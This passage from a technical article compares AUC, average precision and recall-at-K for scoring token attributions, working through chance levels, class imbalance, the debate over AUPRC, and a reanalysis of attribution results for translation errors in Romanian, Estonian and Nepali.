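| 50% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
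| 15% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The point on the ROC curve is the same in all three rows because each coordinate is a fraction of a single class. In the long review, the selection would contain about 13 marked and 78 unmarked tokens. Raising precision to 0.50 at the same recall would require reducing the false positive rate from 0.10 to 0.016.

Suppose each of the film sentence's 17 unmarked tokens appears nine times instead of once, with the copies next to each other in the ranking. The sentence now has 156 tokens and a rationale share of 1.9%. "Dull" is still 1st, but "caring" falls from 4th to 20th and "stopped" from 10th to 66th. AP falls from 0.60 to (1/1 + 2/20 + 3/66)/3 = 0.38. AUC stays at 0.82 because the number of misordered pairs and the total number of pairs both grow ninefold.

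Two tutorials from 2026 contain larger versions of this calculation. Baygin and colleagues, in their guide to performance metrics, drew scores for 100 positive and 100 negative cases from two overlapping bell curves, then repeated each negative case 99 times. AUC was 0.866 before and after, while AP fell from 0.884 to 0.354. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) compared 100 positive cases with 100 negative ones and then with 1,900, keeping the distribution of scores the same. AUC was 0.934 both times, but AP fell from 0.918 to 0.463. At a fixed threshold that found 68% of the positives, precision fell from 94.4% to 47.2%.

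R@K also depends on the share of positives. In the balanced set, that threshold selects 72 cases, 68 of them positive. K is 100, so the top 100 cases include all 72, and R@K is at least 0.68. With 1,900 negatives, the threshold selects 144 cases, again with 68 positives. The top 100 cases are now all among those 144, so they include at most 68 positives, and R@K is at most 0.68.

There is a geometric reason for this. At the R@K cutoff, the selection has K tokens, so the number of wrongly selected tokens equals the number of missed ones. This means that

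FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − TPR),

and R@K is the height at which the ROC curve crosses this line. At a share of 50%, the line runs diagonally across the whole plot, from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. At 2%, it meets the horizontal axis at 0.02. R@16 in the long review therefore depends only on the leftmost 2% of the ROC plot, while AUC averages over its full width.

If the ROC curves of A and B belonged to a text with 784 marked and 784 unmarked tokens, the comparison would look very different:

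| Ranking | Rationale share | AUC | AP | R@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| B | 50% | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| A | 2% | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| B | 2% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With balanced classes, A scores higher on both AUC and R@K, and the two rankings have nearly equal AP. The large disagreement between the metrics appears only when marked tokens are rare.

All of this assumes that the additional unmarked tokens get the same mix of scores as the existing ones. Williams tested the prediction on a constructed problem where that was true. The precision-recall curve calculated from a test set of 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives closely matched the one measured on a set of 500 positives and 5,000 negatives.

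This may not hold for longer texts. If the reviewer added 3,200 tokens of plot summary and the method put them all at the bottom of ranking A, AUC would rise from 0.95 to 0.99. AP would stay at 0.17 and R@16 at 0, because nothing above the marked tokens would have changed. AUC can therefore improve just because a text contains more words that are easy to rank low.

### In what sense AUC is "optimistic"

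Davis and Goadrich warned that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view of an algorithm's performance" when one class is much larger than the other, because many false positives can still amount to a low false positive rate. The 40 irrelevant words at the top of ranking A are an example.

A high AUC doesn't show that the top of the list is good, but that doesn't make AUC biased. Ranking A does put 95% of the pairs in the right order. Rare marks don't inflate the number, since a random ranking still gets 0.5 on average.

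How high can AUC be if the top K tokens contain no marked token at all? In the best such case, K unmarked tokens come first and all K marked ones follow immediately. Each marked token then has K of the n − K unmarked tokens above it, so

highest AUC with R@K = 0: 1 − K/(n − K) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

| Rationale share | Highest AUC with no marked token in the top K |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 |
| 15% | 0.82 |
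| 2% | 0.98 |

When half the tokens are marked, any AUC above zero guarantees at least one marked token in the top K. In the long review, even an AUC of 0.98 does not guarantee this. The guarantee is already missing for the film sentence, which had an AUC of 0.82 and an R@3 of 0.33 but could have had the same AUC with an R@3 of 0. AP is more informative here because, in the long review, it cannot exceed 0.32 if the top 16 tokens are all unmarked.

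AUC can also make the top of a list look worse than it is. B's AUC of 0.75 seems mediocre, yet its first 12 tokens are all correct. AUC is optimistic for rankings like A, where the marked tokens are fairly high but not at the top.

When positives are rare, a ranking with a high AUC can also be a good one. Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, tested a detector for a rare heart condition on 6,713 recordings, 14 of them positive. Its AUC of 0.950 was almost the same as ranking A's, but its AP was 0.595, compared with 0.17 for ranking A, even though positives were about ten times rarer. Altman also points out that a perfect ranking has an AP of 1 at any prevalence. Each false positive near the top does lower AP more when positives are rare.

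### Chance levels

The chance level is the average score over all possible orders of the tokens. For AUC it is 0.5 at any rationale share, because either token of a pair is equally likely to come first. For recall at a fixed k it is k/n, because a random selection of k of the n tokens contains that fraction of the marked ones on average. R@K sets k to the number of marked tokens, m, so its chance level is m/n, the rationale share.

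The chance level of AP is higher than the rationale share, m/n, though people often assume the two are equal. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) makes this assumption. A random ranking does have an expected precision of m/n at every rank, but AP uses only the precision at ranks that hold a marked token, and that token counts towards its own precision. For example, if the token at rank 1 is marked, precision there is 1, whatever the share.

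Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, prove the exact result in a few steps:

1. The token at rank i is marked with probability m/n.
2. If it is marked, m − 1 marks remain for the other n − 1 positions. The i − 1 positions above it therefore hold (i − 1)(m − 1)/(n − 1) marked tokens on average.
3. The expected precision at rank i, given a marked token there, is [1 + (i − 1)(m − 1)/(n − 1)]/i.
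4. Multiplying by m/n, adding up over all n ranks and dividing by m gives the expected AP.

Their theorem covers AP with a cutoff after k items. With k = n, it becomes

expected AP = (m − 1)/(n − 1) + (Hₙ/n) × (n − m)/(n − 1),

where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For the film sentence, H₂₀ = 3.60, and the formula gives 2/19 + 0.180 × 17/19 = 0.27, not 0.15. For the long review, H₈₀₀ = 7.26, and the result is 15/799 + 0.0091 × 784/799 = 0.028, compared with a share of 0.020.

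The formula is easier to interpret in another form:

expected AP = p + (1 − p) × (Hₙ − 1)/(n − 1).

The second term, the excess over the rationale share, shrinks as the text gets longer. For a given length, expected AP is linear in p. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) found this pattern in simulations. Over 100 runs of random predictions at each class ratio, the precision-recall baseline rose roughly in line with the share of positives, while AUC stayed around 0.5.

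| Text | Tokens | Marked | Chance R@K | Lowest possible AP | Chance AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English translation from the first section | 11 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Film sentence | 20 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Tweet with half its tokens marked | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Long review | 800 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

An AP of 0.40 would be below chance for the translation and the tweet, but about 14 times chance for the long review.

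The result has appeared in several forms. *Expected Average Precision* (Aslam, Yilmaz and Pavlu, 2004) gives a formula for the case in which each rank has its own independent probability of holding a relevant document. With every probability set to 0.15 and three relevant documents, the formula gives 0.30 for the film sentence. This is a little too high because the number of marks is fixed at three. The original closed expression for a random ranking appears to be Resta's (2012), from the technical report *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*.

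Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, calculated the expected AP of a random ranking by counting. Five documents, two of them relevant, can be ranked in ten ways, and the mean AP of those rankings is 0.593, higher than the 0.40 share of relevant documents. For longer lists, Bestgen supplied a short program that adds up the probability of each relevant document appearing at each rank. In every case tested with at least 600 documents, the expected AP was within 0.01 of the share of relevant documents. The closed formula explains that threshold, since at n = 600 the excess is just under 0.01 even when p is close to zero.

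Many texts in rationale datasets are much shorter than 600 tokens, and averaging over more of them doesn't remove the excess. A thousand texts like the film sentence still have a mean chance AP of 0.27, because each text contributes its own excess. Pooling their tokens into one list of 20,000 would lower the chance level to 0.15.

When all its scores are tied, the film sentence has a stepwise AP of 0.15, which is lower than the average for random scores. The right baseline for per-text AP is therefore the formula, or random scores run through the same code as the real ones.

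A cutoff also changes the chance level of AP. With 50 items, half of them relevant, and a cutoff at 25, the theorem gives a chance level of only 0.28, because relevant items below the cutoff add nothing to the sum.

### Chance in a single text

A chance level is an average, and a single random ranking can be far from it. The three marks in the film sentence can fall in 1,140 sets of positions. Of these, 44 give an AP of 0.60 or more, so a random ranking does at least as well as the example method 3.9% of the time. The figure is 4.6% for AUC and 40% for R@3, which is so high because one marked token in the top three is enough. R@K is not very informative for a single short text and is useful only as an average over many.

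AUC has the same average under random ranking at every rationale share, but its spread depends on the share. Its standard deviation is

√[(n + 1) / (12 × m × (n − m))],

which is 0.07 for the long review. If annotators had marked 400 of the 800 tokens instead of 16, it would be 0.02. An AUC of 0.60 would then be five standard deviations above chance, whereas in the actual review it is less than one and a half.

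### Comparing texts with different shares

Baygin and colleagues recommend reporting the prevalence next to an AP score. For short texts, it is better to report the exact chance level as well.

We can combine AP and its chance level by dividing AP by chance. The enrichment ratio in the cancer study divides AP by prevalence instead. For the film sentence, this ratio is 0.60/0.15 = 4.0, but dividing by the exact chance level gives only 2.3. Dividing by prevalence is safer in large datasets, where prevalence and chance AP are nearly equal.

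Ratios also favour texts with few marked tokens. The highest possible ratio of AP to exact chance is 3.8 for the film sentence and 36 for the long review. Ranking A has a ratio of 6.1, higher than any ranking of the film sentence could achieve, although its first 40 tokens are all unmarked. An alternative is (AP − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0 on average for random rankings and 1 for a perfect one. This score is 0.45 for the film sentence, 0.14 for A and 0.75 for B.

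Williams describes another approach, which is to recalculate precision as if every dataset had the same class ratio. Adjusting the long review to 15% marked tokens raises the AP of ranking A from 0.17 to 0.59, almost the same as the film sentence's 0.60. This adjustment makes sense for testing whether a method separates marked from unmarked tokens equally well in short and long texts. It is misleading for a tool that highlights words, because a user of ranking A would still see 40 irrelevant words first.

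## The dispute over average precision and imbalanced data

Many machine-learning researchers choose AP or AUPRC over AUC because positives are rare in their data. Fomicheva and colleagues gave this reason when they reported AP for translation errors. *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* (2026) gives the same reason, describing AUPRC as "a more informative criterion for evaluating binary classifiers under significant class imbalance".

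McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this reasoning is wrong. They say the choice of metric should depend on which of a model's mistakes matter most, which the rarity of positives doesn't determine. They searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly with a language model, and found 424 that make the claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it and another 135 cite only works that don't make it.

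### The early case for precision-recall curves

The 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which these papers cite most often (144 times), does recommend precision-recall curves for skewed data. Its main illustration compares two algorithms on a cancer detection dataset. They look about equally good and close to optimal in the ROC plot, but in the precision-recall plot one is clearly better and both have a lot of room for improvement.

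Davis and Goadrich say much less about the areas under the curves. Their example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, described in the previous section, shows that the two areas can rank a pair of curves in opposite orders. They conclude that an algorithm that maximises one area won't necessarily maximise the other, but they don't say that people comparing models should prefer AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues stress the difference between curves and areas, because a curve shows a user many operating points, while an area reduces them to one number.

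Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, also recommend the precision-recall plot as a visual tool, but they use the areas under the curves as evidence too. They simulated scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. Two simulated classifiers had an AUC of 0.8, but one placed more positives at the very top, which they call good early retrieval. The other classifier reached a recall of 0.5 at a false positive rate of 0.16, where its precision was about 75% with balanced classes and about 25% with ten times as many negatives.

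The score distributions in this simulation are simple enough to calculate the expected areas directly:

| Negatives per positive | AUC of both classifiers | AUPRC, poor early retrieval | AUPRC, good early retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

AUPRC already separates the two classifiers when the classes are balanced, and imbalance makes the gap larger.

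Saito and Rehmsmeier also retested five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes. On a test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. MiRFinder had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, 0.106, about twice RNAmicro's 0.054. MiRFinder could reach a precision of about 0.25 at a recall of 0.25, so a biologist who tested its top 111 candidates would find about 28 real genes. That is useful for someone with a small laboratory budget. Someone who needs nearly all the genes might prefer RNAmicro, whose ROC curve is higher over most of its range.

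### Both metrics as averages over the positives

McDermott and colleagues begin by writing the two areas in the same form. Pick a positive item at random and call its score t. FPR(t) is the fraction of negatives that score above t, and P(score > t) is the fraction of all items that do. Their Theorem 1 is

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)],

AUPRC = 1 − P(negative) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)],

where E is the average over the positives. The proof is short. Each area is an average over recall levels, and recall increases by the same amount at every positive, so averaging over recall is the same as averaging over positives. For AUPRC, the quantity to average is precision, which Bayes' rule turns into 1 − P(negative) × FPR(t) / P(score > t).

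For example, in the film sentence with 20 tokens, the false positive rates at "dull", "caring" and "stopped" are 0, 2/17 and 7/17. Their mean is 3/17, so AUC is 1 − 3/17, or 0.82. For AP, each rate is first divided by the share of tokens ranked at or above that marked token. These shares are 1/20, 4/20 and 10/20. (In a short list, the marked token itself has to be counted.) The results are 0, 0.59 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.47. Multiplying this mean by 17/20, the share of tokens without a mark, gives 0.40, so AP is 1 − 0.40, or 0.60.

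We can also interpret the theorem by picturing a reader who goes down the ranking and stops at a randomly chosen marked word. Each metric is 1 minus the average share of unmarked words passed by then, as a fraction of all the unmarked words in the text for AUC and of the words read so far for AP. In ranking A of the long review, the 40 unmarked words at the top are only 5% of all the unmarked words but on average 83% of the words read, so AUC is high and AP is low.

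McDermott and colleagues call P(score > t) the model's firing rate. P(negative) is constant for models tested on the same data, so they conclude that the metrics differ only in this weighting by the firing rate. They infer that class imbalance isn't the deciding factor.

This is right about which end of the ranking AP emphasises, but imbalance affects how strongly it does so. The weight is 1 divided by the firing rate, which equals p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the share of positives. At a recall of 0.8, if half the tokens are in the rationale, the firing rate is at least 0.4, so the weight cannot exceed 2.5. If only 2% of the tokens are in the rationale, the firing rate can be as low as 0.016 and the weight as high as 62.5. This is why rankings A and B had almost equal AP at a share of 50% and very different AP at 2%. We can't infer from imbalance whether the top of the ranking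 deserves more weight, but the choice of metric matters more when the data is imbalanced.

### Correcting one mistake at a time

McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a positive ranked immediately below a negative. Swapping the two corrects the mistake and is the smallest possible improvement to a ranking. Every such swap raises AUC by the same amount, but according to their Theorem 2, it raises AUPRC more if the pair is higher in the ranking.

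| Change to the film sentence | AUC | AP | R@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.824 | 0.600 | 0.33 |
| "caring" moves from rank 4 to 3 | 0.843 | 0.656 | 0.67 |
| "stopped" moves from rank 10 to 9 | 0.843 | 0.611 | 0.33 |

Both swaps add 1/51 to AUC. The first adds 0.056 to AP, and the second adds only 0.011.

There is an exact formula for the gain in AP. When the j-th of K marked tokens moves from rank r to rank r − 1, past an unmarked token, AP increases by

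j / [K × r × (r − 1)].

This gain is the precision at rank r, j/r, divided by r − 1 and by K. It usually shrinks further down the ranking because r grows, but precision can grow too, so the theorem has exceptions. Suppose a text has two marked tokens, at ranks 6 and 8. Moving the first up to rank 5 adds 0.0167 to AP. Moving the second up to rank 7 adds 0.0179, even though it is lower in the ranking. The published proof does not account for these exceptions because it treats the firing rate at the marked token as fixed, but the swap also reduces it. Exceptions occur only when marked tokens are fairly close together some way down the list.

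McDermott and colleagues use the theorem to argue for AUC when nobody knows how a model will be used. They reason that there is then no basis for valuing one correction over another, so the fairest metric weights them all equally. But equal weighting is also an assumption about use. In a text of 800 tokens, most of the possible corrections are at ranks that a reader of highlighted words will never see.

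### Groups with different shares of positives

The third theorem describes a fairness risk. It applies when the data has two groups, one with far fewer positives, and the model is perfectly calibrated for that group, meaning that, for example, 30% of the group's items with a score of 0.3 are positive. As the share of positives in that group approaches zero, it becomes almost certain that the swap that would raise AUPRC most involves two items from the other group.

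This happens because a calibrated model rarely gives high scores in a group with few positives. If 1% of the group is positive, at most 2% of its items can score above 0.5. The items at the top of the combined ranking therefore come mostly from the other group, as do the mistakes that affect AUPRC most.

McDermott and colleagues tested this first on simulated data with a starting AUC of about 0.85 and two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%. In one version they made 50 corrections, each time choosing the swap that most increased either AUC or AUPRC. In a more realistic version they generated 15 random reshufflings at each of 25 steps, moving items by up to three places, and kept the one that scored best on the chosen metric. Choosing by AUC improved both groups together. Choosing by AUPRC mainly improved the group with more positives, and in the second version it lowered the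 other group's AUC. However, the group with fewer positives had only about two among its 200 items in the first version and one among 100 in the second, so its results depended on the positions of very few items.

They then trained models on four real datasets about income, reoffending, bar exams and hospital patients, with groups defined by sex or race. For each combination of dataset and attribute, they compared how strongly higher overall AUPRC and higher overall AUC were associated with a larger AUC gap in favour of the group with more positives. Where the groups had similar shares of positives, the results were mixed. Where the shares differed more, AUPRC was more closely associated with the gap than AUC was. Across the eight combinations, this additional association increased with the difference in shares (Spearman correlation 0.905, p = 0.002). McDermott and colleagues call the effect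 mild, and note that the real groups differed much less than the simulated ones.

The theorem matters less for rationales if researchers compute AP for each text and average the results. Attributions are not calibrated probabilities, and per-text AP never compares tokens from different texts. If researchers pool tokens from all texts instead, a method could gain more AP by improving on texts with many marked tokens than on texts with few.

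### Later evidence

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, defended AUC on different grounds, focusing mainly on comparisons between datasets. They simulated three classifiers of different skill on 10,000 items, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. Each classifier's AUC stayed the same across these proportions, while its AUPRC changed drastically. They also discussed a preprint of the paper by McDermott and colleagues and agreed that the common claim is a misunderstanding.

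They tried to adjust AUPRC for the share of positives by subtracting the chance level, dividing by it, or rescaling the area between its minimum and maximum. None of these removed the effect of imbalance, because that effect depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. The chance-adjusted AP from the previous section has the same limitation. Ranking A scores 0.14 at a rationale share of 2%, but the same ROC curve would give about 0.70 at 50%. Adjusted scores from texts with different rationale shares are therefore still not comparable.

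Richardson and colleagues also present a biological problem that closely resembles scoring tokens. For each amino acid in an antibody, a model predicts whether it will touch the target molecule, and about 27% of them do. A specialised model had an AUC of 0.89, barely above the 0.87 of a simple baseline that uses only how often each position is involved. The gap in AP was larger, at 0.74 against 0.65. AUC was the same when they resampled the negatives to balance the classes, so imbalance doesn't explain the small gap in AUC. The specialised model's advantage was mostly near the top of the ranking.

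They recommend measuring that part of the ranking with a partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate. With a limit of 0.1 and a correction that keeps a random ranking's score at 0.5, the two antibody models differed by 0.07. In the long review, ranking B gets 75% of the possible area up to this limit and ranking A gets 49%, although A has the higher full AUC. Unlike AP, the partial AUC doesn't change with the share of positives if the score distributions stay the same.

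A limit on the false positive rate is hard to choose. A limit of 0.1 allows 78 unmarked words in the long review, far more than a tool would normally highlight. An example from Richardson and colleagues has the same problem. A laboratory can test 100 of 100,000 candidate antibodies, but their suggested limit of 0.1 would allow almost 10,000 false positives. Counting the correct antibodies in the top 100 would match the laboratory's capacity better.

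*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on a large collection of biomedical tables and found that AUC and AUPRC ranked them very similarly. The median Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.949 on balanced datasets and 0.917 on 23 imbalanced ones. Agreement was lower on several highly imbalanced datasets, where the best model also differed more often between the two metrics. A high correlation over 23 models can partly reflect a few weak models that come last on any metric. Studies of attribution methods usually compare fewer methods to find the best one, so differences at the top of the rankings are more likely to affect their conclusions.

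Nikolopoulos (2025) argues in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* that when events are extremely rare, AUC approaches 1 for every reasonable model and no longer separates these models. The paper simulates event rates from 1% to one in a million and reports that F1 and AUPRC also break down. But rarity alone cannot push AUC towards 1. The paper attributes the rise to AUC's insensitivity to prevalence, which would instead keep AUC constant. Adding negatives that are easy to rank low, like the plot summary in the long review, does raise AUC. Richardson and colleagues did this in the antibody data by adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative, and AUPRC did not change. Long documents may contain many such easy tokens, but even Evidence Inference, with a rationale share of 1.3%, is at the mild end of the range that Nikolopoulos studied.

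### Choosing a metric by how people use the explanation

McDermott and colleagues do recommend AUPRC for information retrieval, and for tasks where false positives are much worse than missed positives and fairness between groups isn't a concern. Their example is choosing molecules for expensive drug trials, where only the most promising candidates go forward. They recommend AUC when the use is unknown, when missed positives do serious harm, as in early cancer screening, and when a scarce resource has to be shared fairly between groups. They don't object to reporting both.

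Highlighting a few words for a reader is similar to retrieval. If a tool highlights three words in the film sentence, moving "caring" from rank 4 to 3 puts a second correct word on the screen, while moving "stopped" from rank 10 to 9 changes nothing the reader can see. R@3 reflects this exactly because it rises only for the first change. AP reflects it approximately, rising five times as much for the first change as for the second, whereas AUC rises equally for both.

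This argument for AP and R@k would also apply to a tweet with half of its tokens in the rationale. If ten tokens were marked and three were highlighted, we would still want to know how many of the three are correct. A fixed k of 3 would be better than R@K, which would look at the top ten. Imbalance is therefore an incomplete reason for reporting AP. A better reason is that readers will see only the top of the ranking, and choosing a metric that reflects this is more important when marked tokens are rare.

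AUC is the better choice when people need to find every marked token. Suppose a translator uses attributions to find errors in a machine translation, checking words in order of their scores until all the errors are fixed. With the scores of the film sentence, the translator would check ten words. Moving "caring" up one place would not reduce that number, while moving "stopped" up one place would reduce it by one, yet AP rises far more when "caring" moves. In the long review, the translator would finish after 56 words with ranking A but would need all 800 with ranking B, so AUC's ordering of the two rankings is the useful one here.

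Even so, AUC is only a rough match for this task, since it still rewards moving "caring". Precision at high recall is a more direct measure. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, follow McDermott and colleagues in treating neither AUC nor AUPRC as better in general. They ran a competition to detect early signs of cancer in images of the oesophagus, with 100 normal images for each abnormal one, and reported precision at 90% recall alongside AUC and AUPRC. In the development phase, one team had an AUC of 0.832 and an AUPRC of 0.310, but its precision at 90% recall was only 0.015. At that recall, a doctor using the system would have to check about 67 flagged images for each real case. For the translator, the equivalent is precision at the last marked token, which is 0.30 for the film sentence, 0.29 for ranking A and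 0.02 for ranking B.

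## Translation errors in three language pairs

Fomicheva and colleagues added AP to AUC because they considered AUC too optimistic for imbalanced data, but the balance varied a lot within their own data. In the sentences of their main evaluation, 35% of the words were marked as errors in translations from Romanian, 36% in translations from Estonian and 66% in translations from Nepali, all into English. The three sets therefore provide a natural test of how each metric responds to the share of marked words.

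### From sentence ratings to wrong words

Quality estimation means predicting how good a machine translation is without comparing it to a human translation. Models do this well for whole sentences, but identifying which words are wrong is harder, partly because word-level training labels are expensive. Fomicheva and colleagues trained a model only on sentence ratings and then used its attributions to find the wrong words. If the model gives a sentence a low rating because of its errors, those words should get the highest attributions.

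The model builds on XLM-R, a Transformer trained on text in many languages, and takes the source sentence and its translation together as input. Its predictions correlated well with human ratings for Romanian (0.84) and less well for Estonian and Nepali (both 0.66).

The data came from *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020). For these three languages, it has Wikipedia sentences of 50 to 150 characters, with 7,000 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 in each test set. Professional translators rated each machine translation from 0 to 100. Other translators, who couldn't see the ratings, corrected it. A program then compared the two versions and labelled a word as an error if the translator had deleted or replaced it.

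These labels don't distinguish matters of style from serious mistakes. One Chinese translation has a rating of 73, meaning that it closely preserves the meaning of the source, but the translator rewrote so much of it that the number of edits equalled the number of words. The main evaluation therefore uses only sentences rated below 70, which contain errors according to the rating guidelines. That left 438 Romanian, 640 Estonian and 935 Nepali sentences, and raised the Romanian error rate from 21% to 35%. Fomicheva and colleagues also left out sentences in which none or all of the words were labelled as errors.

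They compared LIME with three other attribution methods:

- Integrated gradients moves gradually from an all-zero input to the real one and averages the gradients along the way.
- The information bottleneck method adds as much noise as possible to the words' representations without spoiling the prediction. Words that tolerate little noise get high scores.
- Attention averages the attention weights over all the parallel attention units in a layer.

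A word is usually wrong only in context, so they applied these three methods to representations inside the network, where each word's representation contains information about the others. They chose layer 10 after comparing the layers on development data. LIME works directly on the text, so it didn't require choosing a layer.

Besides AUC, AP and R@K, they reported top-1 accuracy, the fraction of sentences in which the highest-scored word is an error. This is precision at a cutoff of one word. Picking a word at random would give an expected accuracy equal to the error rate.

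### Better or worse on Nepali?

The results for integrated gradients depend on the metric:

| | Romanian | Estonian | Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| AP | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| R@K | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| AP of random scores | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The attributions find errors best in the Romanian set by AUC, but in the Nepali set by the other three metrics. Every method in the study had its highest AP on Nepali, and so did the random scores. Random scores on Nepali had a higher AP (0.70) than the information bottleneck method on Romanian (0.62).

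The AP of random scores is above the error rate in all three sets, as Bestgen showed it should be for short lists. For 20-word sentences, a typical length here, the exact formula gives 0.44, 0.45 and 0.71, close to the reported values.

### Chance-corrected AP

Chance-corrected AP is the rescaled score from the long-review example, (AP − chance) / (1 − chance). For integrated gradients, it gives:

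- Romanian: (0.72 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) = 0.51
- Estonian: (0.63 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) = 0.30
- Nepali: (0.81 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.37

Romanian now ranks above Nepali, as it does by AUC, and the same happens with most of the other methods. The last row of the next table is for a model that Fomicheva and colleagues trained on word-level labels for comparison.

| Method | AUC, Romanian | AUC, Estonian | AUC, Nepali | Corrected AP, Romanian | Corrected AP, Estonian | Corrected AP, Nepali |
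|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Supervised model | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The correction has the same form as Cohen's kappa. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) applies it to AP to compare US states, but uses the share of positives as the chance level. That works for large datasets but is too low for short sentences. Using the Estonian error rate of 0.36 as the chance level would give random scores a corrected AP of 0.17 instead of 0.

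Han and Kim (2026) use the same formula for attributions in genomics in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*. They measured how much of a known DNA pattern lies within the stretch that an attribution method scores highest. For five proteins that bind to DNA, the chance levels were only 0.04 to 0.07, so the correction changed each score by less than 0.06 and left the three highest in the same order. It was mainly useful for showing that the two lowest scores, 0.009 and 0.013, were no better than chance. On the Nepali translations, where the chance level is 0.70, the correction more than halves the score.

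### What the correction leaves in

As ranking A showed in the previous section, chance-corrected AP still depends on the share of marked words. To estimate the effect here, suppose that a method's false positive rate always equals the square of its recall, which gives an AUC of 2/3, about the same as integrated gradients on Estonian and Nepali. At recall R and error rate p, precision is then

pR / [pR + (1 − p)R²] = p / [p + (1 − p)R].

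In a long text, averaging this over all values of R gives an AP of p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p), compared with a chance level of p.

| Error rate | AUC | AP | Chance-corrected AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 66% | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The corrected score is 0.09 higher at the higher error rate, which is slightly more than the actual difference between Estonian (0.30) and Nepali (0.37). So the corrected scores are not good evidence that integrated gradients works better on Nepali than on Estonian. The gap between Romanian and Nepali is safer evidence, because Romanian scores higher even though the remaining effect of the error rate favours Nepali.

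*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) instead recalculates precision for a fixed share of positives, as Williams does. Top-1 accuracy is a simple example if we treat each language's sentences as one set. On Nepali, the top word from integrated gradients was an error in 91 of 100 sentences and correct in 9. At the Romanian error rate, there would be 3.6 times as many correct words for each error, so the 9 false positives would become about 32 and precision would fall to 91/123 = 0.74, below the 0.84 for Romanian.

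Subtracting chance and rescaling makes the top-1 accuracies nearly equal, at 0.75 for Romanian and 0.74 for Nepali. Recalculating precision gives a different result because it estimates how well a method would do if errors were as rare as in the Romanian set, while rescaling measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the method achieves. Recalculating precision is closer to what we want to know when comparing languages, but for AP it requires the full precision-recall curves, which papers seldom publish.

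### A random baseline that was not random

An earlier preprint of the study reports much higher scores for the random baseline, which lead to a strange result on Estonian. Attention beats the baseline on AUC (0.65 against 0.56), barely beats it on AP (0.57 against 0.56) and clearly loses to it on top-1 accuracy (0.52 against 0.65).

A random ranking could not have produced the baseline's numbers. Random top-1 accuracy should be near the error rate of 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.02 for 640 sentences, so the baseline's 0.65 is far too high. The average AUC of a random ranking should be 0.50, with a standard error of only about 0.005 for sentences of about 20 words.

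The version published in Findings of ACL 2022 explains the discrepancy. There, the same numbers belong to LIME, and the random scores have their own row:

| Estonian | AUC | AP | Top-1 accuracy | R@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
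| Random | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Attention beats the real random baseline on all four metrics. The mistake also affects the chance correction. With the preprint's values for random AP (0.48 for Romanian and 0.75 for Nepali), integrated gradients would get corrected scores of 0.46 and 0.24 instead of 0.51 and 0.37. The Romanian score would still be higher, but the method would look much weaker on Nepali than it is.

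Anyone can run this check on a published table by comparing the random row with the known chance levels.

### Attention against LIME

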